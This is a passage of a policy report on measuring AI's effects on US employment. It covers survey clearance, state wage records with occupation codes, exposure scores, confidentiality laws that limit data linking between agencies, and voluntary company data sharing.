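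Review by OMB is a less convincing safeguard because OMB is part of the White House. Mechanick explains that when a questionnaire may conflict with the administration's priorities, OIRA staff would probably refer it to a political appointee. OMB can also reconsider the common definitions it is supposed to protect. NPR (2025) reported that Mark Calabria, then chief statistician, confirmed that officials might abandon recent changes to the government's racial and ethnic categories. Bloomberg Law's *Stuart Levenbach, Trump’s CFPB Choice, Is Now Chief Statistician* (2026) reports that Levenbach, an OMB official whom President Trump had nominated to run the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, has since taken over the post. And a White House office was unlikely to block the "Super Intelligence" wording on the BTOS form, because the wording came from a presidential order.

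The most serious recent dispute over independence began in August 2025, when Trump fired Erika McEntarfer, the BLS commissioner, after the bureau published a jobs report showing weak growth and large downward revisions to the two previous months. Mutikani (2026) reports in *Veteran economist, insider Matsumoto wins Senate approval as BLS commissioner* that Trump accused her of manipulating the numbers but offered no evidence. Trump first chose E.J. Antoni, a conservative economist and critic of the bureau, to replace her, but withdrew the nomination when some Republicans objected.

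On 7 August 2026 the Senate confirmed Brett Matsumoto, an economist who had joined BLS in 2015. The 51 to 47 vote covered dozens of nominees at once, so it is weak evidence of what senators thought of him. Matsumoto had promised them that career staff would approve any change to data or methods, and that BLS would announce the change and publish the supporting research in advance. Erica Groshen, who ran BLS from 2013 to 2017, was much less worried about him than about Antoni. But she still feared that the administration, which planned to strip job protections from policy staff, would do the same to the people who produce statistics.

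Defenders of strong safeguards can fairly cite McEntarfer's dismissal as proof that a commissioner may lose the job over an unwelcome number. An official count of jobs lost to AI could be just as unwelcome. But the PRA and the Trust Regulation were both in force when she was dismissed in August 2025, and neither prevented it. A longer comment period would not have helped either, because the dispute was about the results rather than the survey questions. Mutikani found no evidence that anyone has manipulated the data since. Hours before Matsumoto's confirmation, BLS published the largest downward revisions since the ones that preceded McEntarfer's dismissal. This suggests that career staff kept working as before, which is a stronger argument for protecting them and their methods than for keeping two rounds of public comment.

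### The reformers' reply

Mechanick answers that an agency can keep testing its questions even if the law shortens the time for public comment. He proposes a single 30-day comment period, which would leave OMB's review of statistical methods in place. If experts are likely to have useful comments on a survey, he would let the agency skip the comment period only if it found an equally good way to consult them.

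The BTOS supplement supports him on one point. Both comment periods had ended by May 2025, but the Bureau did not finish the AI questions until July. It submitted them as a "non-substantive change", a category that requires no public comment. The public therefore commented on a draft, and interviews with firms shaped the final wording.

However, the same dates make the likely saving look smaller. Under Mechanick's timetable, OMB would have had to decide by about 18 February 2025, roughly 100 days earlier than it did. The Bureau would then have had approval for questions it was still testing. Perhaps it would have tested faster if clearance had not taken until May. But faster testing requires experienced staff. BLS, which faces the same task with its time-use questions, had an estimated third or more of its senior posts vacant at the start of 2026.

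## The case for using records the government already holds

Clearance and testing matter only when an agency needs to ask something new. Goldschlag and the Foundation for American Innovation, a technology policy think tank, argue that agencies often don't need new questions to measure changes in jobs, hiring and pay. Employers' quarterly payroll filings, combined with other agencies' records on the same people, could show which occupations are shrinking in far more detail than a survey can.

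Both would keep using surveys. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Improving Federal Survey Data Collection on AI's Workforce Impacts* (2026) drafts three monthly questions on AI use for the Current Population Survey. Like Goldschlag, it opposes the nine senators' proposal to add occupations to JOLTS. Only 7,000 to 8,000 businesses complete that survey each month, and having to describe individual workers would add a lot of work, which might lead some of them to stop responding.

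Reusing records also avoids most of the clearance process under the Paperwork Reduction Act. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) notes that it can produce statistics from payroll filings without any extra reporting by employers or workers. However, BLS has still had to seek clearance for the requests that states make to use one another's records.

### From a payroll to a published figure

After each quarter, employers send their state's unemployment insurance office a wage record for every covered worker. Evermore and Raderman (2026), in *The case for enhanced wage records*, trace the requirement to the aftermath of a 1984 presidential commission on government costs, when Congress made employers report each employee's name, Social Security number and wages. States use the records mainly to assess employers' unemployment tax and to check past wages when someone claims benefits. Neither use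 requires knowing the worker's occupation, so most states have never asked for it.

The tax office then passes the records to the state's labour-market statisticians. They send preliminary data to the Bureau of Labor Statistics about six months after the quarter, for its own research dataset. The Census Bureau gets the records under a separate agreement with each state. It replaces the Social Security numbers with a protected code and uses that code to add facts such as age and sex from other federal records. It also adds information about the employer. The resulting linked employer–employee dataset, Longitudinal Employer-Household Dynamics, covers over 97 percent of private employment, according to a Census Bureau presentation (2022).

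The same people and employers reappear in the records every quarter, so the Bureau can work out who has changed jobs without asking anyone. Suppose a 24-year-old first appears on a bank's payroll in the January–March quarter and is gone by October. The Bureau counts a hire and later a separation. If she then appears on a hospital's payroll, the data show her new employer and pay. If she appears on no other payroll, she may be unemployed, studying or working for herself, and the wage records don't show which. The Bureau adds up millions of such histories to produce the Quarterly Workforce Indicators.

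The Census Bureau's *National QWI (NQWI) Data* gives a typical lag of three quarters, so a release at the end of December 2026 would include data only through March 2026. *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence* (Beech, 2026) gives a lag of only four to six months. The Bureau's figure is safer for national totals, which have to wait for the last state. The Bureau also has to estimate figures for states whose data are missing, and it publishes national totals only for broad industry sectors.

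Industry data are a poor substitute for occupational data. The Washington Workforce Board's *Why Occupational Data Matters* gives the example of Amazon, which may count as a retailer although it employs warehouse workers, software developers and logistics analysts. If AI let Amazon need fewer developers while it hired more warehouse workers, the figures for retail might not change.

### Adding the missing occupations

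States can fill the gap by collecting enhanced wage records, which add fields such as occupation, hours and place of work. Washington State now requires employers to give an occupation code or a job title for each worker. According to the Washington Employment Security Department's *About SOC codes*, an employer enters the worker's Social Security number, name, hours and quarterly wages, then looks up a six-digit code from the federal list of occupations. For someone with several duties, the employer reports the code for the duty that requires the most skill.

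With these fields, Washington could count its paralegals every quarter and see how many had started, left or moved to other work. Because the state also collects hours, it could tell a pay cut from a shorter week. This distinction matters because AI might automate part of a translator's work long before it automates the whole job. So far the state has used the occupation codes mostly for education and training. Its education data centre has used them to show which occupations graduates enter, and found that high proportions of nursing graduates work in their field within a year (ERDC, 2026).

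Washington took about four years to change its own form, even though it did not need federal clearance. The legislature passed the law in 2020. Its *Senate Bill Report* describes reporting as optional until October 2022, with a penalty only for employers who knowingly leave the field out, but the requirement did not begin until reports for the first quarter of 2024. If Citizen Portal's *Washington forum spotlights rollout of occupational data in UI wage records* (2026), an AI-written summary of a public meeting, is accurate, about 73 percent of employers were complying by June 2024, and coverage later reached roughly 95 percent of wage records. By comparison, clearance for the BTOS supplement on AI probably took only about five months. Enhanced wage records are a good way to follow occupations through the 2030s, but a state that started now would probably not have the data for the next few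 years.

The most obvious objection is that states don't collect the same data. Washington collects hours and occupation. According to the LMI Institute, a body for state labour-market analysts, Indiana's additions include occupation, start date, the ZIP code of the main workplace, and whether the job is full-time, part-time or seasonal. Evermore and Raderman contacted states that an education foundation had listed as collecting enhanced records. Of the 16 that replied, six said they collected fewer enhanced records than the list suggested, or none. Large employers and payroll companies complain about having to follow different rules in each state.

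Common standards would help researchers and employers, but progress has been slow. A council of federal and state officials began studying extra fields in 2013 and reported on the need for standards in 2015, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2022). More than a decade later, a House committee's draft for the 2027 budget again recommends that the Labor Department develop such standards. The Foundation for American Innovation suggests that Congress could require states to collect occupation and hours, or pay them to modernise their systems. Funding would matter even with a mandate, because federal funding for running state unemployment offices has fallen by a third since the mid-2000s, adjusted for inflation.

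Coding jobs accurately is also difficult. State officials told Evermore and Raderman that some employers put everyone under one code, such as a hospital that lists its nurses and cleaners as doctors. A consistent error like this does little harm to a trend, but when the hospital corrects its filing, hundreds of doctors seem to disappear in a single quarter. Washington's system lets employers copy the previous quarter's codes, which saves them work but may leave people under codes that no longer describe their jobs.

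Some states are considering asking employers for job titles instead of occupation codes and letting software choose the code. Washington already accepts either. Titles also help with jobs that the federal list handles badly. A commenter quoted in the Washington Employment Security Department's *Concise Explanatory Statement* complained that denturists, who make and fit dentures, share a code with prosthodontists, whose training is very different. Job titles preserve that distinction. They also shift the cost of coding from thousands of small firms to one state office, and the Foundation for American Innovation expects language models to make the matching cheaper. Collecting titles seems a good answer to the cost objection, provided that someone checks the software's choices.

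Taking occupations from income tax returns would achieve national coverage sooner. People write their occupation on Form 1040 in their own words. Bryant and colleagues (2024) combined these entries with job descriptions from the American Community Survey to build a large database of occupations. Goldschlag describes their work as a head start. The Census Bureau could match the resulting codes to wage records person by person. Employers would have nothing new to fill in, and no state would have to change its form.

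Federal staff would have to do the work. They would need approval to use the returns, because tax confidentiality law restricts their use, and time to check how many people they had matched correctly. The returns would also show less precisely when people change occupation. A copywriter who loses her job in June and becomes a teaching assistant in September may not report the new occupation until the following spring. Tax entries could show which occupations people leave over several years, but employers' quarterly occupation codes would be better for spotting a sudden change.

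### How much difference the numbers make

The advantage of wage records is greatest for small groups. If an occupation highly exposed to AI employed 100,000 people aged 22 to 25 nationwide, the Current Population Survey would reach about 45 of them in a month, because it covers roughly 60,000 of about 132 million households, or one in 2,200. Wage records would include about 97,000 of them, based on the Census Bureau's coverage figure.

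Now suppose that a tenth of the jobs disappear within a year.

| | Household survey | Wage records with occupation codes |
|---|---|---|
| Workers found before | 45 | 97,000 |
| Workers found after | 41 | 87,300 |
| Smallest fall that stands out from sampling error | About 17 people, or 38 percent | No sampling error |

The survey count falls by four people, which could easily be chance. The typical chance error in the difference between two such counts is about the square root of their sum, and statisticians usually want a change about twice that size before they take it seriously. A fall from 45 to 28 would just about qualify, because the error would be √73, or about 8.5, and the drop would be 17. These figures are approximate because some households refuse to answer and others take part in both years. Analysts could pool twelve months of interviews, but many would be repeat interviews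 with the same people, and the result would be an annual figure.

Wage records also have errors that having more records does not fix. A change in how a large employer codes its data could create a false fall of several percent or hide a real one. The records omit independent contractors, so a firm that replaced its young employees with freelancers would appear to have eliminated the work. Even so, a ten percent fall would be very hard to miss in wage records, but it would be almost impossible to establish from the survey.

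### Joining records to exposure scores

Once a record has an occupation code, a researcher can look up the code in a table and attach an AI exposure score to the record. BLS published a set of exposure categories for this purpose in August 2026, based on five existing sources. Some of these sources estimate what AI could do in theory, and others draw on what people have used it for. California's employment department said in its *EDD Issues Statement on New U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistic AI-Exposure Categories* that it was working to combine state employment data with measures like these.

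The categories rank occupations only against one another, so "high" does not mean that AI can do most of the job. The Bureau of Labor Statistics warns that the categories do not predict whether employers will adopt AI or replace workers, and do not separate tasks that AI takes over from tasks it helps people do. The theoretical sources assume AI capabilities from mid-2023 or earlier, before AI could carry out long programming tasks on its own. Most of the five sources cover only language models, so they may barely capture an illustrator's exposure to image generators.

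California has already joined scores to claims for unemployment benefits. Claimants choose their last occupation from a list, so the claims record occupation, which most wage records lack. *Tracking AI-Related Job Loss Using Unemployment Insurance Claims Data in California* (Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues, 2026) gave each claim two scores. The "potential" score estimates how much of an occupation's work a language model could do in half the time or less. The "observed" score reflects how often people use Anthropic's Claude for the occupation's tasks. The paper labels the top quarter of scores "high", a group that includes software developers and customer service representatives.

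Occupations with high exposure on the potential score accounted for 30.3 percent of claims in 2023–25, compared with 27.8 percent in 2017–19. The researchers found no statistically significant rise in the share and no statewide surge up to May 2026. But monthly claims from bachelor's degree holders in highly exposed jobs rose from about 13,000 in November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, to more than 22,000 in July 2023, and were still around 16,000 in May 2026. Claims from exposed occupations also rose sharply in the San Francisco Bay Area.

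Hyman and colleagues' data cannot establish that AI contributed to the lasting increase in the Bay Area, though they say the increase indicates that AI-related developments have played a role. Technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back, while interest rates rose. Since their staff mostly work in exposed occupations, claims from exposed workers would have gone up even if nobody had used AI. The average exposure of Bay Area claims began rising several months before ChatGPT's release. Goldschlag cites two studies of private job data, by Frank and colleagues and by Iscenko and Curto Millet, which likewise found that exposed jobs were already declining by then. Hyman and colleagues argue more persuasively that the pandemic does not easily explain why claims were still high in 2026, though this leaves other causes open.

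The claims data also detected layoffs that companies blamed on AI. Around the dates of six such layoffs, claims jumped from roughly 100 a week, mostly among highly exposed workers, and about 58 percent of the affected employees claimed benefits within ten weeks. The method can therefore detect a mass layoff quickly, but it can't show whether the employer's explanation is true, because a software company that cut the same staff to save money would produce the same spike.

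The choice of score also affects the result. For October 2026, the California Policy Lab's *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* (2026) counts 49,800 high-exposure claims a month using the potential score and 64,500 using the observed score, both three-month averages. Employment in equally exposed occupations can also move in opposite directions. Bloomberg Tax's *US Is Starting to See Heavy Job Losses* (2026) reported that employment in 18 occupations that BLS had flagged as exposed fell by 0.2 percent in the year to May 2025, while total employment grew by 0.8 percent. Medical secretaries and assistants were among the 18, but their employment grew quickly.

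### Seeing hires sooner

Benefit claims also miss people who were never hired. Hyman and colleagues found no disproportionate rise among young claimants, whereas Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, using records from the payroll company ADP, found a 16 percent relative fall in employment among AI-exposed workers aged 22 to 25. Both results can be true because a graduate who never gets a first job usually can't claim unemployment benefits. If employers respond to AI mainly by hiring fewer beginners, claims may hardly change.

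The National Directory of New Hires, a federal database used mainly to enforce child support, could help the government measure AI's effects on hiring. Employers must report each new hire to their state within 20 days, and states forward the reports to the directory at least twice a month. Someone who starts work on 1 September 2026 should therefore be in the directory by early October. The same hire would not normally appear in the national Quarterly Workforce Indicators until about the end of June 2027.

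Goldschlag wants the Census Bureau to combine the directory with its linked data. The Bureau already has most workers' ages and job histories, so it could count how many people under 25 had found a first job in each industry, perhaps every month. It would still need occupations from one of the other sources to see whether the missing jobs were for junior programmers or receptionists. The law also limits who may use the directory and for what, so the Bureau would need permission before it could match the records.

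### Linking AI use to workers' records

These additions all improve the figures on outcomes, but none records whether an employer uses AI. Goldschlag recommends linking firms' BTOS answers to their workers' records, which would add that information. This may be the easiest addition to make, because the Census Bureau already holds both. The bureau's *Quarterly Workforce Indicators (QWI)* reports that bureau staff can match the workplace figures behind the indicators to other business data. They would still have to reconcile a survey of whole firms with records of individual workplaces.

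If 10 to 15 percent of the 1.2 million firms in BTOS answered and 18 percent of those used AI, the Bureau would have between 22,000 and 32,000 firms that use AI to study. It could compare accounting firms that adopted AI with similar firms that did not, and check whether both groups had similar trends in hiring young accountants before adoption. If the trends diverged only after adoption, that would be much better evidence than a score assigned to accounting as an occupation. Researchers in Denmark have already used administrative records to study firms that adopt AI.

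The comparison could still mislead. As the Foundation for American Innovation points out, firms may adopt AI while they are expanding or restructuring, either of which would change their hiring anyway. A firm that loses clients to AI would appear in the linked data as a non-user with a shrinking payroll, making adopters look better by comparison. Researchers could partly correct for this by comparing whole industries or regions as well as individual firms, but they would have fewer cases and more alternative explanations to rule out.

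## The case for keeping those records apart

The Census Bureau can match its business survey to its payroll data fairly easily because it already holds both. Most of the other links that reformers want would require one agency to send records to another, and each set of records has its own law on who may see it. Defenders of these laws argue that people give the government accurate information partly because the officials who collect it cannot pass it to anyone who might use it against them.

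### Who may see what

Five statutes and one regulation matter most for statistics on AI and work. In the table, BEA stands for the Bureau of Economic Analysis, which produces gross domestic product figures.

| Law | What it protects | Who may see it | For what purpose | Penalty for misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Title 13, the census law | Answers that people and businesses give the Census Bureau | Sworn staff, including outsiders whom the Bureau swears in | Statistics only | Up to five years in prison, a $5,000 fine, or both |
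| Tax code, section 6103(j) | Tax returns and anything taken from them | The Census Bureau; BEA, for corporations only; not BLS | Censuses, national accounts and related statistics | As for Title 13, and taxpayers can sue for damages |
| CIPSEA | Information an agency collects for statistics under a pledge of confidentiality | The agency's staff and its designated agents | Statistics only, unless the respondent consents to another use | Up to five years in prison, a $250,000 fine, or both |
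| Privacy Act of 1974 | Federal records on individuals, filed by name or number | Agency staff who need them for their work, and others under listed exceptions | Mostly the original purpose or a compatible one | A fine of up to $5,000, and individuals can sue |
| New Hires directory statute | Names, Social Security numbers, hires, wages and benefit claims | Child support agencies and other users named in law | Child support, benefit checks, debt collection and limited research | Penalties up to dismissal, and a $1,000 fine for each act |
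| Federal rule on state unemployment insurance records | Wage records and claims held by states | State staff, and other public officials if state law allows | Running the programme, or the recipient's official duties | Set by state law; a state that breaks the rule can lose federal funding |

The Congressional Research Service's *Census Bureau Data* (2025) notes that a later law may allow larger fines than the $5,000 in Title 13 and the tax code.

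Title 13 and CIPSEA mainly restrict how officials use respondents' answers. The definitions in the U.S. Code (2022) allow an agency to use answers to describe groups "without identifying the individuals or organizations that comprise such groups". They rule out using answers for regulation, law enforcement or any other purpose that affects a particular respondent's rights or benefits. Title 13 also keeps a firm's census answers out of court unless the firm consents.

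The tax code and the New Hires statute instead list the permitted users. An agency that is not listed cannot have the records, however harmless its purpose. *The National Directory of New Hires* (Congressional Research Service, 2025) does not include the Census Bureau among the directory's users, so Congress would have to add the Bureau before Goldschlag's plan to combine the directory with the Bureau's data could proceed.

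The directory's research exception would not help much. It covers studies likely to serve the aims of the welfare or child support programmes, and HHS's *National Directory of New Hires Research Request Form* rules out disclosing names or Social Security numbers, which the Bureau would need to match people. The directory also deletes its records after 24 months. If Congress gave the Bureau access at the end of 2026, the oldest records would date from the end of 2024, two years after ChatGPT came out, so the Bureau could not use the directory to compare hiring before and after its release.

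The Privacy Act leaves room for statistical work. Its matching rules mainly cover agencies that compare files to check someone's eligibility for benefits or recover a debt. The Act, as published by the Justice Department, exempts matches that produce aggregate statistics without personal identifiers, as well as matches for research whose data may not be used to make decisions about individuals. An agency must still publish a notice describing its files on individuals and their routine uses.

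### Why BLS cannot use the Census Bureau's business data

Suppose BLS added an AI question to JOLTS, its monthly survey of job openings, and wanted to know whether sales were growing faster at the employers that used AI. JOLTS does not collect sales figures, so BLS would ask the Census Bureau for its figures, which cover businesses of all kinds and come partly from tax returns.

CIPSEA authorises BLS, BEA and the Census Bureau to share confidential business data under written agreements, in order to improve economic statistics, but it leaves the tax code's restrictions in place. According to the American Economic Association's *Data Synchronization* (2023), the Census Bureau has mixed tax data into most of its business data, so the tax code governs most of the data BLS wants. Section 6103(j) of the code does not list BLS, and it forbids the Census Bureau to pass on anything that could identify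 a taxpayer. BLS can therefore see published totals for an industry but not the sales of the firms in its own survey.

Congress knew about this gap when it passed CIPSEA in 2002 but never enacted the companion tax bill. In its revenue proposals for 2022, 2023 and 2024, the Treasury asked for a change. The most recent bill appears to be *H.R. 10546*, which U.S. Representative Don Beyer introduced on 20 December 2024, two weeks before that Congress ended. It would have added BLS to the list and let the listed agencies share tax data with one another. BLS would have received each business's name, address, industry, sales, number of employees and total wages.

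With the sales figures and employer identification numbers, BLS could answer its question. It would not get the occupations that people write on their personal tax returns, because the bill covers business information. The Census Bureau is a more promising route to the occupation data. It already receives tax data for its linked employer–employee records, according to the Federal Register (2024). However, the Treasury decides by regulation which items the bureau gets, and it might have to add occupation to the list.

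Keeping the lists apart can distort productivity statistics. For 2021, the Census Bureau counted 95,400 workers in semiconductor manufacturing and BLS counted 185,000. BLS and BEA calculate productivity by combining the Census Bureau's output figures with BLS's data on labour. In this industry, that method would give about half the output per worker that the Census Bureau's own count of workers would give. The American Economic Association cites an estimate that the agencies may assign as many as 30 percent of workplaces to different industries. An error of that size could easily hide a productivity gain from AI or create a false one.

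The association's later brief, *Proposal to Amend the U.S. Tax Code* (2024), adds that the change would need no extra spending. That seems optimistic, since the association expected in its 2023 paper that the agencies would need substantial time and resources to bring their lists together. Merging the agencies, as the administration proposed in its 2026 budget, might make that work easier. Former officials told Axios in *Trump cuts threaten jobs, inflation data collection* (2025) that a merger had some merit. But section 6103(j) names the agencies it covers, so Congress would probably have to amend it even if they merged.

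The main objection to the amendment is that it could make taxes harder to collect. *IRS Data, Data Users, and Data Sharing* (Greenia and Mazur 2006) explains that the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) relies on people to report their income voluntarily, and that they do so partly because they believe their returns are confidential. The IRS therefore insists that statistical uses must not interfere with tax collection. This is a good reason to limit who sees returns, but a weak one for excluding BLS in particular. The Census Bureau already receives this kind of business data, and BLS staff would face criminal penalties for leaking it.

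### What respondents risk by answering

The privacy argument is stronger for survey answers and for records on workers. The latest AI supplement to BTOS asked firms whether AI had performed tasks previously done by employees and whether they used it in human resources. An employer who answers yes may reveal something of interest to a union, a labour regulator or a rejected applicant's lawyer. Employers gain almost nothing by answering, so even a small risk is a reason to ignore the survey or tick "no".

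A few such decisions could change the result. Suppose 20,000 firms answer one round, 18 percent of them use AI, and 2 percent of those users, or 72 firms, say it has reduced their headcount. If half of those 72 stopped answering, the share of AI users reporting a reduction would fall from 2 percent to 1 percent. The Bureau would probably not notice, because it would lose only 36 of 20,000 responses.

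Congress accepted this reasoning when it wrote CIPSEA. The U.S. Code's *Statistical agencies* includes the finding that declining trust in confidentiality makes statistics less accurate and less complete. The size of this effect is uncertain. Most firms don't respond to BTOS even though Title 13 protects their answers, so a strong pledge is clearly not enough to make them cooperate. It may still matter to the firms that do respond, especially when they have something to hide.

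Linking also makes people easier to identify. A linked file on a hospital's 300 employees might omit names but give each person's age, sex, occupation, quarter of hire and pay. If only one 24-year-old man joined as a medical coder in the spring, anyone who knows him could look up his salary. Each field that makes the file more useful for studying AI also reduces the number of people who match his description. The American Statistical Association warns that new outside data sources make it easier to identify people in published files, and that agencies have responded by publishing less. AI may increase the risk. In GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a panel of 12 experts warned that using AI can reveal sensitive information in raw data.

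Misuse of records at one agency could also reduce responses to other agencies' surveys. Few employers know that BTOS is covered by Title 13 and JOLTS by CIPSEA, so a firm that reads about a leak at one agency may reasonably stop answering both surveys.

An agency also cannot guarantee that the law behind its promise will last. In 1942 Congress suspended the confidentiality of census records for the war, and in 1943 the Census Bureau gave the Treasury the names and addresses of Japanese Americans in the Washington area. Criminal penalties offer no protection once Congress has made the disclosure legal. If files are kept apart, someone must at least combine them before anyone can misuse the combined data.

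The New Hires directory shows a milder form of the same risk. Congress created it in 1996, mainly to find parents who owed child support. It has since opened the directory to officials who collect student loans, check the incomes of public housing tenants and administer food benefits. Each addition took an act of Congress, so the public could see it happening, but a worker hired in 1996 could not have known how the government would use hiring reports twenty years later.

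### The disputes over federal data since 2025

In March 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to share unclassified records more freely with one another to find waste and fraud. The order also called for the Labor Department to have "unfettered access" to unemployment data, as far as the law allows. Three disputes from that year tested different laws.

The first such case to reach the Supreme Court involved the Department of Government Efficiency, a cost-cutting team set up by the White House. In April 2025 a federal judge in Maryland barred the team from most personal records at the Social Security Administration, finding that the access probably violated the Privacy Act. In June the Supreme Court restored the team's access while the case continued. The Justice Department told the Maryland court in January 2026 that team members had shared agency data through an outside server the agency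 had not approved.

The tax code gave challengers stronger grounds, though judges disagreed about it. In April 2025 the Treasury agreed to give immigration authorities the addresses of people under criminal investigation. A Washington judge refused to block the agreement in May, and an appeals court upheld that refusal in February 2026. The IRS handed over about 47,000 addresses in August 2025, but in November another Washington judge, in a separate case, suspended the sharing after finding that the IRS had probably broken section 6103.

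The Agriculture Department demanded that states hand over personal data on food benefit recipients, and about 20 states sued. They won an early victory in October 2025, when a federal judge in California stopped the department from enforcing the demand against them.

All these rulings were preliminary, and none concerned answers to a statistical survey, so they are not evidence that Title 13 or CIPSEA has failed. They do support the narrower claim that an administration may find new uses for records once it can move them easily, and that a court might not act until the records have been moved. Reformers can fairly reply that their proposals would forbid such uses. But they also need the states' cooperation to get better wage records, and a state that has just sued over one federal demand for data may be slow to agree to another.

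### The figures that agencies withhold

Confidentiality also limits what an agency can publish from data it holds lawfully. If a table shows that only two law firms in a state use AI, each can work out the other's answer. So the Census Bureau has often left such numbers out, a practice called cell suppression. Removing one number is rarely enough, as this invented example shows.

| | Use AI | Do not use AI | Total |
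|---|---|---|---|
| Shops | 40 | 160 | 200 |
| Law firms | 2 | 18 | 20 |
| Total | 42 | 178 | 220 |

If the Bureau removed only the 2, a reader could recover it by subtracting 40 from 42, or 18 from 20. So the Bureau also has to remove the 40 and the 18, and then the 160, because a reader could use it to recover the 40. To protect two law firms, the Bureau has to remove all four detailed figures and leave only the totals.

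This is how a survey of 1.2 million firms can have large gaps. Goldschlag estimates that about 28 percent of state-level figures for the share of firms that reported using AI are missing from 2023 to 2025. About 4 percent of firms used AI at the start of that period, so a round with 20,000 to 30,000 answers would have included 800 to 1,200 AI users nationwide. A state with 0.3 percent of the country's firms would have had between two and four of them.

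With 18 percent of firms using AI, the same state would have between 11 and 16. The gaps may therefore be shrinking as AI spreads, although detailed breakdowns by industry within a state would still have them. The missing figures probably also bias comparisons. States with few firms or little AI use are the most likely to have missing figures, so an average of the published states may overstate adoption.

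Another method is to add small random errors to every figure. The Census Bureau now uses a version of this called differential privacy, which is meant to stop anyone from identifying a person or household with certainty, whatever other published statistics they combine. The Bureau can then publish a number for every state, but the errors distort small numbers most. An error of five firms hardly matters in a state where 1,000 firms use AI, but in a state where only three do, it could reduce the figure to zero or nearly triple it.

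### Giving researchers access without opening the files

Some reformers would leave the records where they are and bring researchers to them. The Census Bureau and other agencies already do this through Federal Statistical Research Data Centers, secure sites where approved researchers can analyse confidential data. A researcher applies with a specific project, passes a background check, gives fingerprints and swears to keep the data confidential. Results must meet confidentiality rules before publication.

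The application portal gives an expected approval time of 12 to 24 weeks, or longer if a state or another outside body must also agree. By comparison, the legal minimum for clearing a new survey is 13 weeks. The centres suit a study of whether firms cut junior hiring after adopting AI, which might take a year anyway, but they are too slow for monthly monitoring. Goldschlag wants more funding for AI research at the centres.

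The proposed National Secure Data Service would go further by helping researchers link records from several agencies. A federal commission suggested it in 2017, with temporary links for each project instead of one permanent central file. Congress authorised a demonstration in 2022, at up to $9 million a year through fiscal year 2027. Because it is a demonstration, it has no standard approval time to compare with that of the data centres. The agencies also have no dedicated funding for coordinated data sharing, so each must seek its share separately, according to the American Statistical Association's *The Nation's Data at Risk* (2025).

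Privacy-preserving linkage would let agencies match records without showing them to one another. In a simple version, two agencies use the same secret key to turn every Social Security number into a code. A third body matches the codes and returns only totals, such as the number of people under 25 hired by firms that use AI.

This reduces the risk of a leak but does not authorize sharing. Tax law lets a recipient pass on tax data only in a form that cannot identify a taxpayer "directly or indirectly", and a code designed to find the same person in another file may well fail that test. One wrong digit also produces a completely different code, so the person's records don't match, and nobody can use the name to correct the error. This could be a problem with wage records, because some states' files lack the information needed to verify Social Security numbers.

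## Should companies supply workforce data by choice or by law?

Linking government files cannot supply information the government never collected. No payroll filing or tax return shows which tasks an employer has handed to AI. AI developers, payroll processors, recruitment sites and employers hold much of that information. An agency can ask them to volunteer it, buy it from them, or rely on a law that makes them report it.

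### The Labor Department's agreements

In August 2026 Keith Sonderling, the acting labour secretary, told Axios that OpenAI, Google, Meta and Amazon were sharing data with his department on how businesses use AI and where they expect adoption to go. He said the department had signed memorandums of understanding with many technology companies and would make its findings public. The data would supplement Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) surveys.

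The Department of Labor has given few details of the terms. It lists 41 founding partners on its hub's website, but not what each will supply, how often, or for how long. A memorandum of understanding usually records two parties' intentions without giving either a right to enforce them, so a partner could probably stop sharing data at any time. The legal protection for the data is also unclear. If companies send figures to BLS under its usual pledge, CIPSEA limits them to statistical use. That limit would not automatically cover figures sent to other offices of the department, which enforces wage and safety laws against some of the same companies.

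Voluntary sharing is attractive mainly because it can reveal things a survey would miss. An AI developer's logs show how many people asked for help with code last week, including people whose managers think nobody in the office uses AI. Nobody has to fill in a questionnaire, and sharing can begin as soon as a company agrees. Taylor Stockton, the department's chief innovation officer, told FedScoop that many of the companies had never shared data in this way with the public or the federal government.

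But companies also choose what to leave out. The Conference Board, a business membership group, warned in *The Department of Labor and AI Data Sharing* that firms with more sensitive job losses may decline to take part. Suppose AI has led 20 of 100 companies to cut staff. If only 6 of those 20 share their data, but 72 of the other 80 do, the department will find cuts at 6 of 78 companies, or about 8 percent instead of 20. Collecting more data from the same volunteers would not correct the error.

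The hub's list of partners has notable gaps. The Foundation for American Innovation recommended agreements with payroll and hiring firms such as ADP, LinkedIn, Revelio Labs and Indeed. LinkedIn and Indeed have joined, but ADP and Revelio are not on the list. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen used ADP's payroll records to find that employment fell among young workers in jobs exposed to AI. Anthropic, whose usage data California uses for its "observed" exposure score, is also absent.

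### What the Workforce Transparency Act would collect

Senators Mark Warner, a Democrat, and Ted Budd, a Republican, introduced the *Workforce Transparency Act of 2026* (S. 4476) on 30 April. The bill would write voluntary sharing of workforce data into law. BLS would run the scheme for the Labor Department, in coordination with the Census Bureau.

| Subject | What the bill provides |
|---|---|
| Participation | AI providers and their large customers may submit data but never have to |
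| Contents | Totals by type of task, place, adult age range and change over time |
| Privacy | No data that could identify a person, household or employer |
| Timing | Nothing from the 91 days before submission; a first submission may reach back two years |
| Contracts | No data that a contract, or a company's own policies, protect from disclosure |
| Publication | A public database and a yearly report to Congress, neither of which may attribute data to a company |
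| Freedom of information | The public cannot request the submissions |
| Refusal | Federal agencies may not draw an adverse inference from a company's decision not to take part |
| Task categories | The department sets and updates them through rulemaking, with public notice and comment |
| Enforcement | The department can seek a court order against knowing and wilful misrepresentation |

The listed contents all describe how people use AI and do not include figures on hiring, pay or layoffs. The list is not exhaustive, so a company could add other totals. On jobs, the bill only sets up a working group to improve public data that combine age and occupation.

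The privacy clause would also rule out the customer lists that Goldschlag wants AI companies to share. Data supplied under S. 4476 could not identify an employer, so the Census Bureau would have nothing to match with its payroll records.

The contract clause could distort data on how AI is used at work. If a law firm's agreement with an AI provider forbids any disclosure of how the firm's lawyers use the product, the provider would leave the firm out but still count lawyers elsewhere who use personal accounts. Large employers are the most likely to negotiate such terms. A provider could also reduce what it submits by promising more confidentiality in its own policies.

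Because BLS could not name the companies contributing to the database, readers might mistake a change in participation for a change in how people use AI. Suppose company A reports 600 million requests, half of them for coding, and company B reports 400 million, a fifth of them for coding. Coding accounts for 38 percent of the combined total. If B then stops taking part, the share rises to 50 percent even though nobody's use of AI has changed. BLS could warn readers that the set of contributors had changed, but with only two or three contributors, even a warning might reveal which company had left.

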